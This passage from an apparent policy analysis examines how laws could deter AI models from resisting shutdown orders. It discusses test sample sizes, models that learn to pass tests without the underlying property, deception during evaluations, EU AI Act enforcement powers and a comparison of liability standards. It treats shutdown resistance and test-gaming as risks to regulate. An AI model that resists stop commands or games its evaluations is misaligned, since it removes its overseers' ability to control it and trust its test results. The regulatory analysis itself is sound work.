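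Even a perfect test supports the limit only for conditions like those tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets two requirements besides sample size. The test inputs must represent real use, and passing must reflect a real property of the model, since a model can learn to pass without having that property. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. If a given rate of resistance is below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result from 100,000 independent trials can't double the odds that a model resists at half that rate rather than at the full rate. The invented model's rate is already below 1 in 70,000.

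As a remedy, Kaur proposes tests that separate good models from bad ones more sharply. Suppose that all 100 events come from the 100,000 orders a year that arrive unsigned and late in a task. The model then resists 1 in 1,000 of those orders, and 3,000 clean trials on them provide as much evidence as 300,000 on the ordinary mix. This works only if the regulator is right about which orders the model resists, so it should still test some orders of every kind.

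Real use also provides evidence, since customers give the model 300,000 stop commands in about 11 days. A law could allow a limited release first and a full one only if the logs are good. In the modest version, this is a cheap way to learn, because an unprotected model would resist about three times and do €150,000 of harm. In the disaster version, the same three events carry €30 million of expected harm, which is hard to justify as an experiment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that, in general, a clean record limits the overall risk only when combined with a model of what failures cost.

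### Whether a failed test is a breach

If the law counted each resisted order in a test as a violation, 300,000 trials of the unprotected model would produce about three violations. At €2.2 million each, the developer would owe €6.7 million for running the test, so it would be better off not testing.

SB 53's exception for deception during an evaluation only partly avoids this. In the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it would not apply to a model that unexpectedly deceived its developer during a coding benchmark. For shutdown, it would be better to distinguish isolated environments from real work, whatever the purpose of the test.

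The AI Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must also not market a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way. Test results are therefore evidence about a later release, which seems the right use for them:

> It is a violation to release a system, or to continue supplying it, after tests have shown that it exceeds the regulator's limit. Resistance in an isolated test environment is not a violation.

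Outsiders must also be able to check the results. An early print of New York's bill, from the State Senate, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep the records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. The testing duty drafted earlier should require the same detail, including for failed and abandoned tests.

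### After the developer finds out

Suppose an update disables safeguard A without anyone noticing, and the model goes back to resisting 100 times a year. Each week of delay adds about 1.7 events, which cost €87,000 in the modest version and €17 million in the disaster version. The law therefore needs to specify when the developer must act.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has "reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform distributors and deployers. The standard is sensible but vague for rare events, because a single event is unsurprising for a model that normally has 10 a year. A numerical trigger would help, such as three events in one week. That would happen by chance about once in 1,000 weeks at the normal rate, but in about three weeks out of ten at the higher rate. The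 law could require the developer to investigate every event, and to restore the safeguard or restrict the model within days if three occur in a week.

A regulator needs powers besides fines, especially against a developer with too little to lose. The €2 billion company had no financial reason to buy B under strict liability, but an order to install B or leave the market would give it one. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can order a company to comply within a set period and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it is late. For a company with an annual turnover of €3 billion, the maximum is about €411,000 a day, which would add up to more than the yearly cost of B after 49 days.

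The AI Office can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied misleading information (Article 75b, EUR-Lex). Binding commitments suit shutdown resistance well because the developer probably knows better than the regulator which fix will work, but the regulator may accept a weak fix to close the case. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing (Article 93, European Commission).

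The penalty sections of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. An early version of the RAISE Act also allowed court orders, and it banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone adapting either current law to cover shutdown should add powers to order correction and to suspend the model while the developer works on it.

### Outcomes and a checklist

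The table gives the safeguards that each standard would lead the developer to install. The fines assume a regulator that detects every event.

| Standard | Modest harm | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster, developer has only €2bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | None | None |
| Negligence | A; victims bear the last 10 events | A and B, if claimants can prove the risk | B only if nearly every victim can sue and win |
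| Strict liability for harm | A; developer pays for the last 10 events | A and B | A |
| Fine of €2.5m per event, no defence | A and B, at 44 times the benefit | A and B | A and B |
| The same fine with a due-diligence defence | A; breach but no penalty | A and B, unless the developer can prove the risk is small | A and B |
| Best efforts, code lists only A | A | A | A |
| Best efforts, "reasonably practicable" | A | A and B | A and B, if the regulator enforces it |
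| Release limit of 1 in 5 million, with power to withdraw | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| Duty to report only | None | None | None |

Anyone judging a draft can ask:

1. Which legal person breaks the rule, and by doing what?
2. Can that person comply without leaving the market? If not, does the legislature intend that?
3. What is one violation, and what would 10 of them cost?
4. After allowing for undetected events, does the fine exceed the cost of the safeguard it is meant to bring about?
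5. Who loses if nobody can prove how likely a disaster is?
6. How many tests must the developer run, under what conditions, and who sees the failures?
7. Would the developer be better off not testing?
8. What must the developer do after it discovers resistance, and by when?
9. Can the regulator order a correction or withdrawal before anyone is hurt?
10. Who compensates the victims when the developer has done everything the rule requires?
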